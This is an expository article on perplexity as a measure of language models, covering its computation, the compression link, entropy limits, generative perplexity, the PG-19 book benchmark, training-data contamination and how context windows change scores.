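# Perplexity as a measure of language models: books, mathematics papers, code and formal proofs

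## What perplexity measures and how it is computed

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage, and perplexity combines the probabilities it gave to an actual passage into one number. A lower number means better prediction. If a model has a perplexity of 10 on a novel, its predictions were, on average, as uncertain at each step as a choice among ten equally likely options. Speech researchers introduced the measure in 1977, and developers have long used it to track progress. It requires no human graders or questions with known answers, only text that the developers kept out of training, called held-out text. Only experiments can show whether a model with lower perplexity also answers more questions correctly or writes more programs that run.

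### From next-token probabilities to one number

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, a program picks one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Scoring an existing text is simpler because the next token is already known, so the evaluator only looks up the probability the model gave it. One pass of the model computes these probabilities for every position in the text (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*).

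The chain rule of probability joins the separate predictions into a probability for the whole passage:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This identity is exact, but using it requires a model that predicts each token from the earlier ones alone. Models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides, do not supply these factors. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* says that perplexity is not well defined for them.

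The product shrinks fast. A thousand tokens at a probability of 0.1 each give 10 to the power of −1000, and a longer text always looks less probable than a shorter one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by the number of tokens removes the effect of sheer length. The result is the loss, or cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=\exp(\text{loss})$$

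If a model gives probability 1/k to each of k options at every step, its loss is log k and its perplexity is k. A perplexity of k is therefore usually read as meaning that the model was as uncertain as a uniform choice among k options. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gave to what happened, so its inverse can differ from the share of correct best guesses. For example, suppose a source has two possible outcomes, one of which occurs 90% of the time, and a model gives them exactly those probabilities. The perplexity is 1.38 and its inverse is 0.72, but the model's best guess is correct 90% of the time. A single badly predicted token can also raise perplexity considerably. A token given a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to the total loss, and a token given probability zero makes the perplexity infinite.

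Suppose a tokenizer cuts the phrase "the cat purred" into four tokens, "the", " cat", " purr" and "ed", with each space attached to the token that follows it, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.5. In base-2 logarithms, the losses on the four tokens are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, for a total of 7 bits. The phrase has three words and 14 bytes (in plain English text one character takes one byte), so dividing the 7 bits by the number of tokens, words or bytes gives different scores.

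| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | 7 ÷ 4 | 1.75 |
| Token-level perplexity | 2 to the power 1.75 | 3.36 |
| Word-level perplexity | 2 to the power 7/3 | 5.04 |
| Bits per byte (BPB) | 7 ÷ 14 | 0.5 |
| Byte-level perplexity | 2 to the power 0.5 | 1.41 |

The base of the logarithm does not affect perplexity as long as the exponential uses the same base. With natural logarithms, the loss here is 1.213 nats per token, and e to the power 1.213 is again 3.36. Dividing a loss in nats by 0.693 converts it to bits.

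With N tokens, W words and B bytes in the text, the conversions are:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{word}}=\text{PPL}_{\text{token}}^{\,N/W},\qquad \text{BPB}=\frac{N}{B}\log_2\text{PPL}_{\text{token}}=\frac{W}{B}\log_2\text{PPL}_{\text{word}}$$

Converting a published perplexity therefore requires the token count as well as the score. Suppose a different tokenizer treats "purred" as one token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.0625, the product of the probabilities of the two tokens it replaces. The phrase still takes 7 bits to encode, but it now has three tokens, so token-level perplexity rises from 3.36 to 5.04 although the prediction is no worse. Word-level perplexity and BPB do not change. This is why Biderman and colleagues report scores per word and per byte in lm-eval, though dividing by bytes does not remove every effect of the tokenizer.

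For a collection of documents, the formula divides the total loss by the total number of tokens. Averaging the perplexities of the documents gives a different result. For example, two documents of equal length with perplexities of 4 and 16 have losses of 2 and 4 bits per token. The average loss is 3 bits, so their joint perplexity is 2^3 = 8, whereas the average of their perplexities is 10.

### Loss as code length

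If someone used the model to compress the phrase in the example, the file would also be almost exactly 7 bits long. The method is arithmetic coding, which represents a text as a number between 0 and 1. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the piece for "the", which has length 1/2. It divides that piece among the possible second tokens in the same way and keeps the quarter for " cat", which has length 1/8. The length falls to 1/64 after " purr" and 1/128 after "ed". Identifying an interval of that length takes about seven binary digits, because 128 is 2 to the seventh power. The decoder runs the same model, divides the interval the same way, and recovers each token by finding which piece contains the number. Likely tokens shrink the interval only slightly, so they add little to the length of the file.

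*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives a bound on the method's overhead of two bits above the total loss for the entire output, however long it is. Lowering a model's loss on a text and shortening the compressed file are therefore the same task. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) compressed the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia archive. The standard program gzip reduced the file to 32.3% of its size, while Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, reduced it to 8.9%, or about 0.71 bits per byte. The model processed the file in separate chunks of 2,048 bytes, with no memory from one to the next. Under the same restriction, gzip reduced the file only to 48.1%.

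That figure leaves out the model itself, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 2 takes up 14 gigabytes. When Delétang and colleagues included the parameters, the compressed gigabyte came to about 14 times its original size. Perplexity also ignores the model's size, which is reasonable for a measure of prediction, but it means that a low score doesn't show how large a model achieved it. Llama 2 may also have been trained on much of this Wikipedia text, in which case 8.9% overstates how well it compresses text it hasn't seen.

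### The entropy floor

No model can push its expected loss to zero on text that has more than one possible continuation. Suppose that after a certain phrase writers use word X three times in four and word Y once in four. A model that gives X a probability of 0.75, matching its true frequency, has an expected loss of 0.81 bits, the lowest possible. A model that splits its probability evenly has an expected loss of 1 bit. A model that gives X a probability of 0.95 has a loss of only 0.07 bits when X appears but 4.3 bits when Y does. Its expected loss is 1.14 bits, so an overconfident model can do worse than one that treats both words as equally likely.

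The general result splits the expected loss into two parts. Write P for the true distribution of the text and M for the model:

$$H(P,M)=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)$$

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(P/M) over text drawn from P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches P. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(M/P) cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of M/P, which is at most log 1, or zero. Franca and Tong (2026) point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that H(P) is the same for every model once the text and the tokenizer are fixed, so two models' expected losses differ only because one matches the text's distribution more closely.

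The floor applies only to average loss over text that was not used to build the model. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) shows why with an extreme example, a model that assigns probability one to the test passage and zero to every other string of the same length. Its loss on that passage is zero, even though it contains no general information about English.

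Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) used a guessing game to estimate the entropy of English, the lowest average number of bits per letter that any model can achieve. A person saw the start of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next letter, with the space counting as a 27th letter. In one trial the guesser got 89 of 129 letters right at the first attempt. In a longer experiment the guesser kept trying until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. This list of numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use it to recover the text, as the decoder does in arithmetic coding. The entropy of the numbers therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of the letters, and Shannon derived a lower bound from the same counts. With about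 100 letters of preceding text, the bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 for 27 equally likely symbols. Shannon warned of considerable sampling error, and the figures rest on only a hundred samples from one biography of Jefferson.

The word "perplexity" came from speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek described the recogniser's task as a search for the word sequence W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W), where A is the recorded sound. The language model supplies P(W), the probability that the speaker would say those words. The difficulty of this task depends less on vocabulary size than on how many words are plausible at each point. A system with a thousand words has an easy task if only three of them can ever come next. In 1977 Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker presented perplexity to the Acoustical Society of America as a measure of this difficulty. Researchers only later began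 using it as a score for ranking models.

Brown and colleagues at IBM used it in the later way. Their model predicted each word from the two before it, using statistics from 583 million words, and reached 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American prose. They called the model's central idea "almost moronic" as linguistics and invited others to improve on their result. They claimed that lower cross-entropy leads directly to better performance in speech recognition, translation and spelling correction. By the end of the decade, speech researchers were finding language models with much lower perplexity that did not reduce the number of misrecognised words.

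Modern models have reached Shannon's range. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on 925 short stories from Reddit and found a loss of 2.56 nats per token, a perplexity of about 13. At three to four characters per token, that is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character. Models may still be above the lowest possible loss. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how the loss per character changes as a model sees more of the preceding text. On web pages it was still falling at around 10,000 characters, while on poetry it seemed to level off. These measurements do not rule out an older conjecture that the entropy per character of English falls to zero as the preceding text grows without limit. For any realistic length of text, the lowest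 possible loss is above zero, but nobody knows what it is, so nobody can tell from a model's loss how much it could still improve.

### Likely text and good text

The calculations so far use a fixed human text. Researchers also compute the perplexity of text written by a model, using either the same model or a separate one to score it. This is called generative perplexity. It looks the same as ordinary perplexity in a table of results, but a low value does not mean that the writing is good.

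Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, each continuing the opening of a web document. They varied only the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations (here 16) and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Pure sampling draws at random from the model's full distribution, and nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (here 95%). The last column of the table gives the share of passages that ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

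| Text | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Text generated by beam search has one-eighth the perplexity of human writing, but it is often repetitive gibberish. When continuing a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search with a wider beam repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico until the passage ended. Holtzman and colleagues found a feedback loop behind this, in which the model gives a phrase a higher probability of recurring each time it recurs. On a score that combined perplexity with human judgements of how typical a passage seemed, nucleus sampling ranked first with 0.97, while a more cautious sampling rule with a perplexity of 3.48 scored 0.08.

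Even a perfect model would have this problem. If the source that produces X three times in four generates each symbol independently, its most probable sequence of 100 symbols is all Xs, with a perplexity of 1.33. The source almost never produces that sequence. Its typical output contains about 25 Ys per 100 symbols and has a perplexity near 1.75. Holtzman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, also conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text repeatedly turns to less probable and more informative words. That is plausible, but the arithmetic alone explains why the most likely text is unrepresentative.

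If GPT-2's distribution had matched that of human writers, text produced by pure sampling would have had about the same perplexity as the human continuations. Its perplexity was almost twice as high. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the excess to an unreliable tail of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. Random sampling soon picks one of these tokens, which throws the passage off course. They recommend generating text whose perplexity is close to that of human text, rather than as low as possible.

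Generative perplexity has nevertheless become a standard score for diffusion language models, which refine many positions of a text in parallel and for which finding the exact probability of a given text takes too much computation. Franca and Tong split the logarithm of this score into an entropy plus a divergence, as one does with the ordinary loss, but the entropy is now that of the generator's own output. A generator can lower this entropy by producing less varied text, and the best possible score goes to one that always outputs the sequence to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability. A generator cannot do this in held-out evaluation, because the evaluator chooses the text.

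They then built generators that had no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens of a web corpus in order of frequency, beginning with a comma, "the" and a full stop. GPT-2 Large gave this list a perplexity of 19.6, probably because the list becomes easy to predict once it starts over. Real web text scored 17.1, and Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 20.7, slightly worse than the list. As a safeguard, researchers often also report the variety of tokens within each sample, but the list scored higher than real text on that measure. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for diffusion models, includes an even simpler case, a generator that returns the same human-written passage on every run, which can score well on both measures.

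## PG-19: scoring models on whole books

The choice of held-out text limits what a score can show. A test made of short articles, for example, cannot show whether a model benefits from a name that last appeared 50,000 words earlier. In *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019) therefore released a benchmark of whole books. They took the texts from Project Gutenberg, a volunteer library of out-of-copyright works, and kept only books from before 1919 to avoid copyright disputes, hence the name PG-19. The collection has 28,752 books averaging 69,000 words. Of these, 28,602 books (almost two billion words) are for training, 50 for validation (choosing settings during development) and 100 for the final test.

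### Why earlier corpora did not serve

Articles in the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, average 355 words. Wikipedia articles in the WikiText-103 corpus average 3,600 words, but by 2019 the best models already seemed to draw on text several thousand words back, so even these articles were too short to test longer memory. Enwik8 is a single file of 100 million bytes from Wikipedia, but Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues point out in *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) that it strings together short, unrelated articles, most of them stubs with markup and no actual text. The file is therefore a poor test of long memory, though it works well for its original purpose of testing data compression. Among existing book collections, BookCorpus was no longer distributed because of licensing problems, and LAMBADA, a word-prediction test based on books, keeps at most a couple of paragraphs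 from each.

Many older benchmarks also have a closed vocabulary. The Penn Treebank version that most researchers use keeps 10,000 words and replaces all others with a placeholder. In a novel, this would remove many of the characters' names. Rae and colleagues kept every rare word, which makes PG-19 an open-vocabulary benchmark, and let developers choose their own tokenizers. To keep scores comparable, they asked everyone to report word-level perplexity, dividing the total loss by the same word counts, 3,007,061 for the validation books and 6,966,499 for the test books.

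### From bits per token to a published score

Hutchins and colleagues spell out the conversion for their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Its loss on the test books was 3.22 bits per token. Their tokenizer cut these books into 10,229,476 tokens, or 1.468 per word, so the model needed 4.728 bits per word:

$$3.22\times\frac{10{,}229{,}476}{6{,}966{,}499}=4.728,\qquad 2^{4.728}\approx 26.5$$

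The same model has a token-level perplexity of 2 to the power 3.22, or 9.3, on the same books. A loss that rounds to 3.22 could give a word-level perplexity anywhere between about 26.4 and 26.6.

The models that set records on PG-19 were all designed to use more distant text without excessive computation. A standard Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, compares each token with every earlier token in its context, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the context length. The Compressive Transformer of Rae and colleagues keeps detailed records of recent tokens and compresses older records two to one into a second memory. The Routing Transformer sorts tokens into clusters and compares only those in the same cluster. The Block-Recurrent Transformer processes a book in blocks of 512 tokens and carries a fixed number of summary vectors from each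 block to the next. The last model in the table, from Lingle's *Transformer-VQ* (2023), approximates the stored records with entries from a short fixed list, so distant text takes up little space.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Vocabulary | Word-level perplexity, test books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Compressive Transformer | unknown | 32,000 | 33.6 |
| 2021 | Routing Transformer | 490 million | 98,000 | 33.2 |
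| 2022 | Perceiver AR | 975 million | 32,000 | 28.9 |
| 2022 | Block-Recurrent Transformer | 650 million | 32,000 | 28.46 |
| 2022 | Block-Recurrent Transformer | 1.3 billion | 32,000 | 26.50 |
| 2023 | Transformer-VQ | 1.3 billion | 32,000 | 26.6 |

Perplexity fell by 21% from the first score to the best, but the corresponding loss fell by only 7%, from 5.07 to 4.73 bits per word. The improvement in the table reflects both better designs and bigger models. The two Block-Recurrent Transformers share a design, and doubling the parameters lowered perplexity by two points, more than a quarter of the total decline since 2019.

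Hutchins and colleagues warn against reading such a table as a ranking of designs, because the tokenizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size, number of training steps and optimizer all affect perplexity. They consider published perplexities of different models comparable only if everything else is strictly controlled. They ran one controlled comparison with the Memorizing Transformer, using smaller models and identical settings. Both models scored 3.53 bits per token on PG-19, but theirs trained almost twice as fast. The gap between 26.5 and 26.6 at the bottom of the table means even less, because it amounts to about 0.004 bits per token, and retraining their smaller models with different random seeds changed the results by 0.002 to 0.007 bits.

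Their experiment with tokenizers shows how far a single choice can move the score. They trained one of the smaller models again and again with the same settings and changed only the vocabulary. These are some of the results:

| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Bits per token | Word-level perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bytes | 5.93 | 0.960 | 51.61 |
| 512, built from PG-19 | 2.60 | 2.125 | 46.16 |
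| 8,000, built from PG-19 | 1.66 | 3.289 | 43.94 |
| 32,000, built from PG-19 | 1.47 | 3.647 | 40.93 |
| 32,000, from Google's T5 model | 1.51 | 3.525 | 40.08 |
| 128,000, built from PG-19 | 1.38 | 3.830 | 39.37 |

Bits per token rise down most of the table while word-level perplexity falls. Dividing by a fixed word count corrects for token length, but the word-level perplexities still differ by up to 12 points, more than the full range of published results on the benchmark. Part of this spread reflects a real difference between the models. A segment of 4,096 tokens covers about 2,800 words with the 32,000-token vocabulary built from PG-19, but only about 700 words in bytes, so the byte-level model has less context for its predictions and trains on less text at each step.

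For their large models, Hutchins and colleagues replaced the T5 vocabulary with their own of the same size. They report that this raised bits per token but slightly improved word-level perplexity, because their vocabulary produces fewer tokens. In the table, bits per token did rise, but word-level perplexity was slightly worse with their vocabulary (40.93) than with T5's (40.08). They may have had other training runs in mind, and the comparison is not quite fair because the T5 tokenizer discards some whitespace, which leaves its model less to predict. The 128,000-token vocabulary is a safer example of their point.

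### One unreadable book

The Compressive Transformer has a perplexity of 33.6 on the test books and 43.4 on the validation books. This difference, for the same model, is larger than all the progress in the table of records. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar gap and traces most of it to one validation book, an annotated edition of *The Canterbury Tales and Other Poems*. Its notes alternate with the verse line by line, and the processed file is unreadable. Removing this book shrank the gap from about 10 points to about 3. With only 50 books in the validation set, one bad file can change the score by more than several years of work on better models, so a validation score from one paper is of little use for comparison with a test score from another.

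### Names, chapter titles and boilerplate

A model might have a lower perplexity on whole books because it uses the plot better to predict the text, or just because it predicts the characters' names better. On WikiText-103, Rae and colleagues found that their compressed memory helped mostly with rare words, lowering perplexity by about 20% on words that occur fewer than 100 times in the training text and by 2.6% on the most frequent ones.

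Hutchins and colleagues ran their recurrent model on five randomly chosen test books and compared it with a Transformer-XL, an older design that here could directly access only the previous 512 tokens. They ranked the tokens in each book by how much better their model had predicted them. Of the 20 tokens in the top four for each book, 17 belonged to proper names, two were words from chapter titles listed in the table of contents, and one was "tja", a Dutch interjection in a play. In 19 of the 20 cases, the word did not occur in the preceding 512 tokens, so the model must have carried it forward in its summary vectors. In the memoirs of Marie Antoinette, for example, a man called Gomin returns after a long absence. Once the first letter of his name had appeared, the recurrent model gave the rest a probability of 69%, while Transformer-XL gave it about three in a million.

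These are extreme cases by design, and the average improvement was small, with 3.53 bits per token against 3.58 for a conventional model that used about as much compute. But the pattern also held in the top 40 tokens from each book. It disappeared when they reversed the ranking to find where Transformer-XL did better, and the names were mixed with common words.

In a second test, Hutchins and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without erasing its summary vectors every 4,096 tokens. Again, erasing them hurt predictions most on names and chapter titles. In *Baby Mine*, a novel by Margaret Mayo, one of the largest drops came at token 71,244, in the closing line where Project Gutenberg repeats the book's title. The model gave the word "Baby" a probability of 9% with its memory intact and about three in a million without it. It had kept the title available across the whole book,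 but part of the benefit of long memory on PG-19 evidently comes from text that the library added. Hutchins and colleagues concluded that their model was not doing much complex reasoning with its memory. The version that did best overall keeps a running average of earlier blocks. They left tests on tasks such as answering questions about books to later work.

### How much of the distant text matters

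Sun and colleagues had studied the same question a year earlier by changing a model's input text. They used the Routing Transformer, which accepts 8,192 tokens and held the PG-19 record at the time, and a simpler "local" version of it in which each layer attends only to the previous 256 tokens. The local version had a perplexity of 38.3 on the test books, compared with 33.2 for the Routing Transformer. For their experiments, they scored 220,000 tokens from the 49 readable validation books, always near the end of a long input so that each token had plenty of text before it.

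First they varied the amount of preceding text. The Routing Transformer's perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens, and the local version's began to level off at about 1,000. The gap between them was about the same at every length. If the Routing Transformer's advantage came from distant text, the gap should have widened as more of that text became available. Most of the advantage must therefore come from better use of nearby words.

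The average hides some tokens that benefit from longer context. About a tenth of the scored tokens had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and the Routing Transformer's predictions of these kept improving as the context grew to 8,000 tokens. Later researchers call tokens that depend on distant text "key tokens". The model had also learned to count chapters. When Sun and colleagues changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V" in the novel *Keith of the Border*, the loss on the next chapter number, 2,300 tokens later, rose by more than 10. Continuous stories and fiction benefited from up to about 5,000 tokens of context, but 31 of the 49 books were discontinuous works such as magazines, textbooks and story collections.

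They then shuffled the words in up to 6,000 tokens of distant text, or replaced them with a passage from a different book, and left at least the last 2,000 tokens unchanged. Overall perplexity hardly moved, and shuffling lowered it slightly. Perplexity rose only on certain groups of tokens, mostly the later pieces of split words and words that the model could have copied from far back. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, found something similar on Wikipedia. Shuffling the words within each sentence, or deleting everything except the nouns, removed less than 15% of the information that their models could use from mid- and long-range context. These models seem to have used distant text mainly as a list of words that might come up again.

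*Lost in the Middle* (2023) connects this with a theorem by Sharan and colleagues. The theorem shows that if the past and future of a text share only a bounded amount of information, a longer context can improve the average prediction only marginally. A small average gain therefore does not prove that a model is failing to use helpful context, because the extra text may add little useful information, at least when every token has the same weight.

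In their most informative experiment, Sun and colleagues scored the models on a task instead of reporting perplexity. They showed each model a passage from a book and six possible continuations of 128 tokens, one genuine and five from elsewhere in the same book. The continuation with the lowest perplexity counted as the model's answer. Over 7,000 such questions, the two models had almost identical accuracy, and both did poorly, although one was five points better on PG-19. Context beyond 2,000 tokens did not help either model. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the result is not evidence of what a 2026 model can do with a book. But it does show that a model can be clearly better on PG-19 without being better at recognising what happens next.

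### Have current models already seen the books?

Lingle compared Transformer-VQ only with models that had no extra training data, so all the scores in the table of records come from models trained only on PG-19's training books. General-purpose models learn from much larger collections, so nobody can be sure that a test text is new to them. Rae and colleagues had already faced this problem on WikiText-103. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 170 gigabytes of text, had reached a perplexity of 10.7, far better than their own 17.1, but they could not tell how much of the test set was in its training text.

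PG-19 has since become training data. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) identifies it as part of RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. *Nob-MIAs* (2024) reports that The Pile, another widely used collection, also contains it, which means that the open models Pythia and OpenLLaMA were trained on PG-19 too. Both papers describe PG-19 as a set of 28,752 books, which is the size of the entire benchmark, so the training data probably included the 150 validation and test books.

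A model can train on a book without memorising it. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and it reproduced nearly the whole book by continuing from its own output. They then tested Llama 3.1 70B on nine Gutenberg books passage by passage, comparing its next 30 tokens with the original. It recalled five of the books well, including a typical passage of *Alice* perfectly, and the other four badly. Two of those four were added to Project Gutenberg after the model's training data ended, and the other two were obscure works with no more than two reader ratings on Goodreads. Across 32 books, popularity and accurate recall had a correlation of 0.5 in a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to bring out memorised text.

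Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study of 200 books and 14 models, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model, given the preceding 50 tokens, would produce it word for word at least once in a thousand attempts. Most models had not memorised most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*. Neither team set out to test PG-19's 100 test books. The five that Hutchins and colleagues drew at random include *An Unsentimental Journey through Cornwall* and the second volume of *Travels in Morocco*. If the rest are similarly obscure, models should rarely recall long passages word for word.

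Even a little memorisation would distort the scores, though. The threshold of one in a thousand over 50 tokens implies an average probability of about 87% per token, or a loss of 0.2 bits. If a model with a loss of 3.22 bits per token had memorised 5% of the test text to this standard and predicted the rest as before, its word-level perplexity would drop from 26.5 to about 22.7. That is more than half the improvement researchers achieved between 2019 and 2022.

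Perplexity is a poor detector of such leaks. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) compares sentences from Gutenberg books that occur in The Pile with sentences that do not, and finds that Pythia models give the two groups very similar perplexities. The leaked sentences were slightly more probable, but they may simply have been easier sentences. Another method is to compare PG-19 with books that Project Gutenberg added later, as *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* does with works from the same decades. But *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) shows that Project Gutenberg changed the format of its prefaces in the meantime. For example, a link that once ended in ".htm" now ends in ".html", which is enough to tell old files from new ones without a model. *Apertus* (2025) sets up a cleaner experiment by inserting selected Gutenberg passages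 into an open model's training data between 1 and 128 times, so researchers know exactly how often the model saw each one.

### PG-19 in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PG-19, but rarely to compete for the lowest word-level perplexity. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) uses it as training text. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) uses it as one of six sources, along with government reports, meeting transcripts and Python code, to check whether perplexity stays low when the input grows from the training length of 3,000 tokens to 20,000. *Jet-Long* (2026), which presents a method for extending a model's context, measures perplexity on 1,024 tokens that follow 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of text, then averages the perplexities of the 100 test books. These scores are per token, and averaging by book gives a different number from pooling the loss, so they are not comparable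 with the earlier series of word-level scores that ended at 26.5.

The average PG-19 test book is also too short for some long-context tests. It has about 102,000 tokens with the tokenizer of Hutchins and colleagues, whereas Nakanishi (2026), in *Screening Is Enough*, measured perplexity at up to about 131,000 tokens, 32 times the training length of 4,096. Nakanishi trained the models on SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, so their training data may also overlap with the benchmark.

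Such overlap matters less when both sides of a comparison use the same model. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) calls PG-19 the standard quality check for methods that compress a model's cache. The cache stores results for earlier tokens and takes up much of the memory when inputs are long. At 64,000 tokens, compression changed perplexity by 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.004), although the passages differed widely in difficulty. Any memorised text lowers perplexity both with and without compression, so most of its effect cancels out.

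The absolute scores in the same experiment are much harder to interpret. Without compression, perplexity was about 12.3 with 8,000 tokens of context, 9.0 with 64,000 and 7.2 with 128,000. The Block-Recurrent Transformer of 2022 scored 26.5 per word and 9.3 per token, so the newer model's 12.3 looks far better than the first figure and somewhat worse than the second. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* attributes the fall from 12.3 to 7.2 to the longer context. Differences between the passages may also have contributed, and so may the model's memory of the books, because a longer excerpt makes a familiar text easier to recognise.

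## One text, several scores: how context and document length change perplexity

A model's perplexity on a text depends on how much of the text the model is given for each prediction. Every model has a maximum input length, and evaluators often choose a shorter one to save time or memory. They have to split texts that are longer than this limit, and how they split them can change the score more than switching to a much larger model would.

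### Why the first tokens cost more

The first token of a book is hard to predict because no text comes before it. A few pages in, the earlier text has established the language, the subject and several names, so the next token is easier to predict. When an evaluator cuts the book into separate pieces, the model has no earlier text to use at the start of each piece, even if the piece begins in the middle of a sentence. *Shortformer* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2020) calls the difficulty of predicting these first tokens the "early token curse".

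In a piece of N tokens, the first token has no context and the last has N − 1 earlier tokens. A token has (N − 1)/2 earlier tokens on average, about half the length of the piece. In pieces of 1,024 tokens, 94% of tokens have more than 64 tokens before them, but in pieces of 128 tokens only about half do.

Write ℓ(n) for the average loss on a token that has n tokens of context. The loss on separate pieces is the average of ℓ over every context length from 0 to N − 1:

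$$\text{loss}_{\text{pieces}}(N)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\ell(n)$$

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) writes the loss of a language model in the same way. If ℓ falls as n grows, longer pieces give a lower perplexity for the same model and text.

### Three ways to score a long text

The simplest procedure splits the document into separate pieces. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a 4,500-token document and a model that accepts 2,048 tokens. The evaluator runs the model on pieces of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens, adds up the losses and divides by 4,500. Each token passes through the model only once, so the procedure takes little compute. Their evaluation library, lm-eval, uses it for this reason and because early tokens, which have little context before them, make up a smaller share of longer pieces.

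With overlapping windows, the evaluator moves a window of N tokens forward by a fixed stride of S tokens and scores only the S new ones. The other N − S tokens serve as context, so every token scored after the first window has at least N − S tokens before it. Hugging Face compared this method with splitting the text into separate pieces, using GPT-2 Large, which accepts 1,024 tokens, and WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was 19.44 with separate pieces and 16.44 with a stride of 512, a difference of 0.24 bits per token.

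With windows of N tokens, a smaller stride S gives tokens more context but requires about N/S times as many passes as separate pieces. *Megatron-LM* (2019) used a stride of 32 tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) used strides ranging from 10 tokens for 2,000-token windows to 400 tokens for 64,000-token windows, so that nearly all tokens in a comparison had a similar amount of context. These strides require 160 to 200 times as many passes as separate pieces.

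If the full text fits in the model's context window, the evaluator can run the model once and score each token using all the tokens before it. This avoids repeated work, but the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length. The table shows how much computation it takes to score a text of 8,192 tokens, with pieces and windows of 1,024 tokens.

| Procedure | Passes | Tokens processed | Token pairs compared, per layer | Average context |
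|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces | 8 | 8,192 | 4.2 million | 512 |
| Overlapping windows, stride 512 | 15 | 15,360 | 7.9 million | 736 |
| Overlapping windows, stride 1 | 7,169 | 7.3 million | 3.8 billion | 959 |
| One pass over the full text | 1 | 8,192 | 33.6 million | 4,096 |

A stride of 1 is rarely worth the extra computing time. With a window of 3,072 tokens, Press and colleagues scored 14,700 tokens per second when they split the text into separate pieces and 5 per second with a stride of 1. They describe this as almost 300 times slower, but their speeds differ by a factor of about 2,900, close to the expected 3,072. A stride of 512 gave the same perplexity as a stride of 1 and ran 500 times faster.

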